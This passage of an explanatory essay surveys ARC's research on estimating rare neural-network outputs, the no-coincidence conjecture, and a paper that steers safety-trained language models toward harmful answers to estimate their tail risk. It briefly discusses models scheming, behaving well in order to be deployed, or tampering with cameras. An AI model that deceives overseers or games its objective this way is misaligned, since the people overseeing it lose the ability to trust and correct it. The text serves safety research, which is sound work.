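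ARC has also used the estimates for training. It trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, adjusting the weights to lower the estimated error instead of the error measured on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the algorithm has good guarantees only for random weights and training makes the weights less random.

The algorithm's only explanation of the network is the assumption that its weights are random. Nobody selected these networks, so there are no bits of optimization for an explanation to match. ARC reports errors and operation counts, but no total surprise. The explanation may not count as zero bits, even though the procedure is the same for every network, because the algorithm uses all 327,680 weights, and ARC counted bits for looking at the actual parameters when it scored M2,2.

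### A contest that sampling has led

ARC has asked other people to improve on its algorithm through the White-Box Estimation Challenge, run with the contest platform AIcrowd. Contestants' programs receive the weights of random networks and a computing budget, and must estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd multiplies each program's squared error by the share of the budget it used, counting any share below a set minimum as that minimum. The lowest score wins.

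Contestants in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) White-Box Estimation Challenge may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

In Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, with a budget equivalent to about 65,000 runs. The best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks wider and shallower (1,024 neurons by 16 layers) to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance.

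No winners have been announced yet. Phase 2 accepts entries until 17 October 2026, and a contestant's forum post says winners will be announced on 15 November. AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on fresh networks when Phase 2 opened, and it doesn't appear to have published those results.

*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), a contestant's own write-up, describes an entry that replaced random inputs with a fixed set of carefully spread directions. Directions are enough because doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output. The entry scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling on the public networks, partly because it used less computation. Its squared error alone was 2.7 times lower. It used the same directions for every network, regardless of how each was built.

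Other contestants combined sampling with limited use of the network's structure. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) surveys the published write-ups with the help of a language model. Several entries saved computation by skipping neurons that almost never fire. One team cut its error by 17.6% by using a cumulant calculation partway through the network to correct its sampled averages. The same team's best method without sampling had about eight times the error of a fixed set of directions.

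Depth seems to have hurt the pure cumulant methods. According to the first version of *A technique census of Phase 1*, tracking third-order cumulants brought a 46-fold gain at a depth of 4 but only a 1.3-fold gain at a depth of 32, where it was also unstable.

These results come only from contestants who chose to publish, and scores on the public networks are provisional. The organizers removed the top two entries from the public leaderboard because their errors were implausibly low. The new leader scored about 35 times better than plain sampling, but its author hadn't explained how it worked. It might use structure in a way that nobody else has found.

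Phase 2 could turn out differently. jamesrahenry compared a cumulant-style method with plain sampling at a range of widths and depths, and found that they performed about equally at the Phase 1 size. At a width of 1,024, the cumulant-style method outperformed sampling to a depth of at least 48. But the comparison allowed only two sampled runs per neuron of width, or 2,048 runs, while the Phase 2 budget is again enough for about 65,000.

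At least one Phase 2 entry combines both approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an estimate that is three-quarters covariance propagation and one-quarter sampling, with an error about 25% below its baseline. You would expect that reduction if the two errors were unrelated and sampling's squared error were three times as large, because those weights would then be optimal and would cut the squared error by a quarter.

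The contest has little to do with explanations so far, because its networks are random, its target is an average rather than a rare output, and its score has no term for surprise. It does test ARC's belief that reasoning from the weights should beat sampling even in this simplest case. On the evidence published so far, reasoning from the weights does not beat sampling at 32 layers.

### Harmful answers from a steered model

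The rare-output estimates closest to practical use come from importance sampling on language models with safety training. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick the models, and had another model judge the answers.

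| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

(For the single answer, the model always chose its most likely next token.)

Angell and colleagues avoid drawing 10,000 answers for every request by making an unsafe version of the model. They average the model's activations on harmful and on safe examples, take the difference, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. They then sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it, divided by the unsafe version's probability.

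Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives one once in ten. In 500 tries, the unsafe version produces about 50 harmful answers. If each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, each counts as 0.001 of an answer, for a total of 0.05. Dividing by the 500 tries gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000.

In practice the weights vary a lot, and a few answers can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this variation by keeping the unsafe version close to the original model. For example, the unsafe version might write only the first few tokens, and the original model would write the rest. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

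The paper reports that these estimates match brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, based on comparing 500 to 1,000 samples from the unsafe version with 10,000 from the original. However, 10,000 samples are a weak reference for the rarest answers. A harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in them, and the comparison leaves out requests where that happened. The reported figure is therefore most convincing for probabilities of about one in 1,000 or more. It also covers only the samples for each request, not the runs used to build and tune the unsafe version.

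Some of the estimates are far too low to check. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, the highest estimate among the rewordings of this one was 1.5 in 1,000, or 300 million times higher. So you can learn very little about how a model will behave in use from an estimate for a single wording.

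One method estimates the probability of a harmful output for many requests and looks at how the estimates are spread. If 1% of requests have a probability above some threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 100 will. A test on 7,725 reworded requests used 30% of them to predict the worst cases among the rest, and the predictions were reliable. However, both sets came from the same source, and real users might ask very different things.

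The method needs access to the model's weights but doesn't explain the model. Steering makes harmful answers more common without showing why the original model gives them. Angell and colleagues don't score the steering direction in bits, and a score would mean little, because the estimate is right on average for any direction that keeps all of the original model's possible answers possible. A bad direction only makes the estimate noisier. In ARC's approach, by contrast, a false claim about independence makes the estimate wrong however much computation you use.

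That is an advantage over explanations nobody can check, but it depends on the unsafe version producing the harmful answers. If the original model can do harm in a way that steering doesn't make more common, 500 samples will probably contain no example, and the estimate will be too low with no sign of the error. Like ARC's detector, the judge has to recognize the harm. The tests cover only single answers from models that don't reason before they reply.

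## Whether low-surprise explanations exist and can be found

Scoring explanations is only useful if networks have explanations that score well and somebody can find them. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano treats these as two separate bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is "very likely". The second is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it, and he gives this less than even odds. ARC could be right about the first even if it is wrong about the second, because a short explanation might take too long to find.

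### Coincidences and reasons

The case for the first bet comes from mathematics. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) asks why mathematicians are confident about things nobody has proved, such as that every digit appears equally often in π. Nobody can even rule out that the digits of π are all 0s and 1s after some point. But Gowers argues that a bias in the digits would need a reason, and that almost any reason he can imagine would make the bias visible within the first million digits. Computers have calculated 62.8 trillion digits, and they show no pattern. He calls the assumption behind this argument the no-coincidence principle: any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

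One of his examples is the number e^(π√163), which is about 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925. Someone who calculated only twelve decimal places would think it was a whole number. It is so close to a whole number because it is the sum of a series whose first two terms are 640,320³ and 744, and whose other terms are tiny.

Gowers limits the principle to sufficiently natural statements, because otherwise you could invent an artificial statement to fit any set of numbers. ARC would like a test that doesn't depend on taste, and Hilton suggests using the complexity of the statement. A coincidence then needs a reason only if its surprise is much larger than the number of bits it takes to specify. For example, 10 bits can specify 1,024 possible coincidences. If each has a 1% chance, about ten will happen, and none of those needs a reason.

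Matolcsi says ARC's researchers went through many famous theorems and conjectures and nearly always found a convincing argument about as simple as the statement. The most worrying exception was the Hadamard conjecture, which is about square grids of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect such a grid to exist for every size that is a multiple of 4, but ARC couldn't find a simple reason why. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple reason for it, which Matolcsi calls awkward.

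### The computational version

ARC first tried to make the principle precise using circuits that always output TRUE, like Hilton's. This didn't work, because many random circuits have a constant output, so the property isn't surprising. A computer could also check it fairly reliably by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without any explanation.

Neyman set out the current version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It uses reversible circuits, in which you can always work out a gate's inputs from its outputs. The circuit C takes 3*n* bits and returns 3*n* bits. It has property P if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verifier, an algorithm that takes a circuit and a string of advice and either accepts or doesn't, such that:

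- The verifier runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of the size of its input.
- For every C with property P, there is advice that makes the verifier accept, and its length is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes the verifier accept.

To see how rare property P is, suppose the circuit scrambles its inputs completely. There are 2^(2*n*) inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each gives an output ending in *n* zeros with probability 2^−*n*, so you would expect 2^*n* such outputs. The chance of getting none is about e^(−2^*n*), which for *n* = 20 is a surprise of about 1.5 million bits. A random circuit of that size, as ARC defines it, has 8,000 gates and takes about 186,000 bits to write down. (ARC doesn't give these bit counts, but they follow from its definitions.) So there are far too few circuits for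 even one to have property P by luck, and by Hilton's test, a circuit that does have it needs a reason. Sometimes the reason is obvious, such as when a circuit flips every bit and the zeros at the end of an input become ones.

The 99% matters because if the verifier had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, NP = coNP means that whenever a puzzle with easily checked solutions has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Gowers calls this an extraordinary consequence. Because the verifier is allowed to be wrong about 1% of circuits, it can accept a good reason that isn't a proof.

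ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves the first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2*n*. Only 2^*n* inputs to the scrambled part end in *n* zeros, and each has a 2^−*n* chance of producing an output that also does. About 37% of these circuits have no input that does this, so they have property P. The verifier can't distinguish them from the rest, so it has to accept all circuits of this kind.

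Even if the conjecture is true, it gives ARC less than it needs. A circuit either has property P or doesn't, but ARC wants probabilities. The conjecture also doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the advice, and ARC concedes that the advice might not describe the circuit's structure at all.

### What would refute the conjecture

You couldn't refute the conjecture by producing circuits and short proofs that they have property P, because a verifier could take the proofs as advice. Neyman points out that someone could instead prove that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying which one.

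Refuting the conjecture outright would be extremely hard. If NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists and the conjecture is true, provided that property P is as rare as it seems. A refutation would therefore also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, which is one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A proof of the conjecture may be just as hard to find. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has property P by sheer luck.

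The evidence will therefore probably be indirect. Hilton says that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if random reversible circuits had property P fairly often, since having the property would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments, small circuits with property P had very obvious structure, but small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to find.

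Other people have started to work on the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This could count against the conjecture, because if a stronger assumption reduced the error rate below one in the total number of circuits, the verifier would never be wrong, which would imply NP = coNP. In the notes *refuting NCP*, a sceptic argues that the principle should hold for many "squishy" (roughly, compressible) systems for "dumb reasons", but not in general. That might be enough for ARC if trained networks are squishy.

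### A version for neural networks

Reversible circuits differ greatly from neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random neural networks that scramble their inputs similarly. They found that very wide networks have nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when each neuron's activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

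Setting negative totals to zero doesn't meet this condition, because its average output is 0.399. If two inputs produce activations with a correlation of 0.5 in one layer, the correlation rises to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 in the next three, so the network gradually stops distinguishing between the inputs. If you subtract 0.399 from every neuron's output and rescale the weights to match, the correlation falls instead, to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29.

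Dunbar and Aaronson then propose a version of the conjecture for random networks of this type. The inputs are all 2^*n* strings of *n* values, each +1 or −1, and the surprising property is that no input makes all *n* outputs negative. They say they are agnostic about whether this version of the conjecture is true.

As written, the claim seems to be false for an uninteresting reason. If the outputs behave like coin flips, each input makes them all negative with probability 2^−*n*. A random network would then have one such input on average, and about 37% of random networks would have none. The verifier can't accept that 37% and also reject 99% of random networks. Using only half of the outputs would fix this, because a random network would then have an average of 2^(*n*/2) inputs that make them all negative, and having none would be an outrageous coincidence.

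Dunbar and Aaronson also say that if ARC's conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models. That doesn't follow, because the conjecture covers every circuit with property P, so a few strange ones could make it false. They also show only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, whereas for reversible circuits it is exponentially small, and they say that matching this might take an exponentially wide network.

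### Explaining a network while it trains

Christiano's argument for the second bet also relies on the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in training, now finds much more complicated phenomena, so perhaps it can find their explanations too. But the comparison may be too favorable. Gowers says that to use their time well, mathematicians have to judge which statements are likely to have easy proofs. They have therefore probably worked most on phenomena they had some hope of explaining, whereas training doesn't choose networks by whether they are likely to be explainable.

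ARC calls its version of the second bet "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a string of random bits into a network's parameters. ARC conjectures that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that takes the same random bits and returns an explanation, in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The estimator must then match sampling on average over the random bits as well as over contexts. If E takes exactly as long as T, the total running time doubles, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

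E follows the whole of training, which can reveal things that nobody could feasibly work out from the finished weights. Suppose a training process multiplies two huge primes, stores only the product in the network, and makes the network misbehave whenever its input is one of the two primes. If you could tell, for every number *k*, whether the network misbehaves on at least one input below *k*, you could find the smaller prime by repeatedly halving the range, and so factor the product. Nobody knows an efficient way to do that. But an algorithm that followed the training would have had access to the primes and could answer immediately.

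Ordinary training wouldn't do this by design, but ARC worries that it could build, step by step, a mechanism that is just as hard to recognize afterwards. A reader of *Returning to ARC* said that the agenda sounded like a bet on P = NP. Following the training also partly answers that objection. Explaining any finished network from its weights alone might well require something like P = NP, but E only has to explain what T built, with access to the steps T took.

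It also means that E has to exist from the start of training. Matolcsi thinks this could be fatal to the plan if ARC took its method to a company that was still training new versions of a model it had built years earlier. ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. Language models also spend most of their training learning to predict text, before anyone knows which later behaviors will matter. The explanation would therefore have to cover everything that makes the model good at prediction, in a form that could later explain something more specific, which Matolcsi finds daunting.

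### From random networks to trained ones

ARC compares its goal to a proof by induction. The base case is a network with random weights, where ARC's methods already beat sampling if the network is wide and not too deep. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates a good explanation after each step of gradient descent so that it remains good for the new weights. ARC has a rough idea of how this could work but expects it to be much harder than the base case.

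ARC's method for random networks tracks only the lowest-order departures from a bell curve, but in a trained network a specific higher-order departure can matter much more.

As an extreme case, suppose 20 neurons each output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and training has made the last one always equal the product of the other 19. Any 19 of the neurons are independent, so an estimator that tracks relationships among up to 19 neurons finds no relationship. But the product of all 20 is always +1, so a detector that fires when the product is −1 never fires. The estimator would give it a 50% chance of firing.

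The estimator can't check every group of 20, because a layer of 256 neurons has about 3 × 10^29 such groups. But specifying the group that matters adds only about 98 bits to the explanation, and an algorithm that tracked the relationship as it formed during training might have been able to record the group. This is the kind of advice ARC has in mind, though it doesn't yet have an algorithm that produces it for realistic networks. Christiano says ARC will give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

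### Facts that come from the world

Matolcsi's main objection concerns what he calls empirical regularities. If you type "Barack" into GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, it continues with "Obama". The full reason involves an election, the economy of 2008 and everything that led up to them, none of which is in the weights. Within the network, it is a brute fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack".

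The no-coincidence principle is about mathematics, so it doesn't imply that facts like this have explanations. ARC could treat them as axioms, which need no explanation, but then it has to decide what else counts as an axiom. If it also accepts "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact learned from the data, its explanation will never show that the model behaves well in order to be deployed.

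Explaining too much is also a problem. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. Explaining both by gravity would be more elegant, but a search rewarded for finding that explanation could use up its compute rediscovering Newton's physics before it got to anything related to deception.

Surprise accounting deals with part of this. If the network stores the two facts separately, training had to get each one right, just as it had to set every slot in the network that memorized 1,024 answers. Pointing out that gravity accounts for both facts doesn't reduce the number of bits, so an explanation doesn't score better for including physics that the network doesn't use. But the score doesn't show where a search with a limited budget should look first.

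Some of a model's success also depends on things outside it, such as the software that runs its code or what it finds when it searches the internet. ARC again answered that the explanation only has to contain as much knowledge as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how this fits with ARC's aim of explaining the model's real accuracy rather than the model's own estimate of it.

Explanations in terms of goals pose a further difficulty. You expect to find food in a shop because its staff are competent and want the shelves full, and you don't need to know who supplies the food. An explanation of an AI system that works with people or other AI systems would need similar shortcuts. But the explanation "this system is good at making the cameras show a diamond" doesn't distinguish a system that guards the diamond from one that tampers with the cameras.

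### ARC's replies

One reply was that training already deals with a similar problem. Nobody specifies which facts a language model should memorize, such as the name "Barack Obama", and which it should derive from a more general idea, such as that fruit falls. Training settles this as it lowers the model's loss. If the search for an explanation ran in parallel with training and had the right objective, it might treat as axioms only the facts the model had memorized. Deception wouldn't be one of them, because it follows from other things the model has learned.

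Matolcsi wasn't persuaded. He wasn't very surprised that training learns a useful model of the world, since that lowers the loss. But the search for an explanation would have to reliably explain scheming even when scheming didn't affect performance, without explaining other things that didn't affect performance either. He didn't see what objective would achieve that.

An ARC researcher, speaking personally, replied to his post and agreed that the objections were serious. The researcher thought the best case for the work was an intermediate goal, a formal theory of heuristic explanations that could be applied convincingly to neural networks. The researcher thought this theory would be useful for something even if the larger plan changed.

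Matolcsi asked for an application that didn't depend on solving empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, the researcher decided that Matolcsi was basically right, because any model realistic enough to have alignment problems will have learned from real data. The only exception they found was estimating the probability of a rare output when the input distribution and the event both have exact mathematical definitions.

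They didn't find this especially compelling. The model would still have learned from real data, so the explanation would have to be limited to the parts of the model that affected the event, and it wasn't clear that those parts would be free of empirical regularities. Requiring an exact definition of the inputs and the event also leaves out many situations people care about.

That is a significant concession, because the exception is close to ARC's stated reason for wanting explanations. A tail probability for a real language model would depend on facts about the world as well as on the network's calculations. The researcher still thought that empirical regularities were no harder than the formal problem, and would be easier to work on once ARC had a theory of explanations. But the researcher agreed that both were worth working on at once.

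### The odds

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Success would require an automatic, efficient way to find explanations of trained models, including those trained on real-world data. The explanations would also have to answer questions that sampling can't, but that should be easy for someone who understood the model. So his 10% already accounts for Matolcsi's main objection. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

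Matolcsi puts the chance of the ambitious plan working at roughly zero. He admits that this may sound overconfident, but says that with so much at stake, he would have been obliged to keep working at ARC if he had thought the chance was any higher. He recalls that his former colleagues usually put it at 10 to 20%.

Neither Christiano nor Matolcsi is a neutral judge, since Christiano runs ARC and Matolcsi left because he had lost confidence in its plan. There seems to be no detailed assessment of the whole agenda by anyone who has never worked at ARC. One reader of *Returning to ARC* claims to have calculated the accuracy of M16,10, the 432-parameter AlgoZoo network, directly from its weights. The code is private, and the only public account is a summary by a language model. According to the summary, the result matches the sampling estimate exactly, at 0.953019. Random sampling would need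 more than 100 billion runs to be that precise, so both numbers may come from the same sampled inputs.

Small networks like those in AlgZoo avoid the problem of empirical regularities because their tasks have exact definitions. Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He presumably means explaining them with a general method, since ARC has already analyzed the smallest ones by hand.

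Matolcsi says he would be extremely impressed and surprised if a single method explained several networks doing different tasks of this kind, and that this would give him hope for more realistic ones. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
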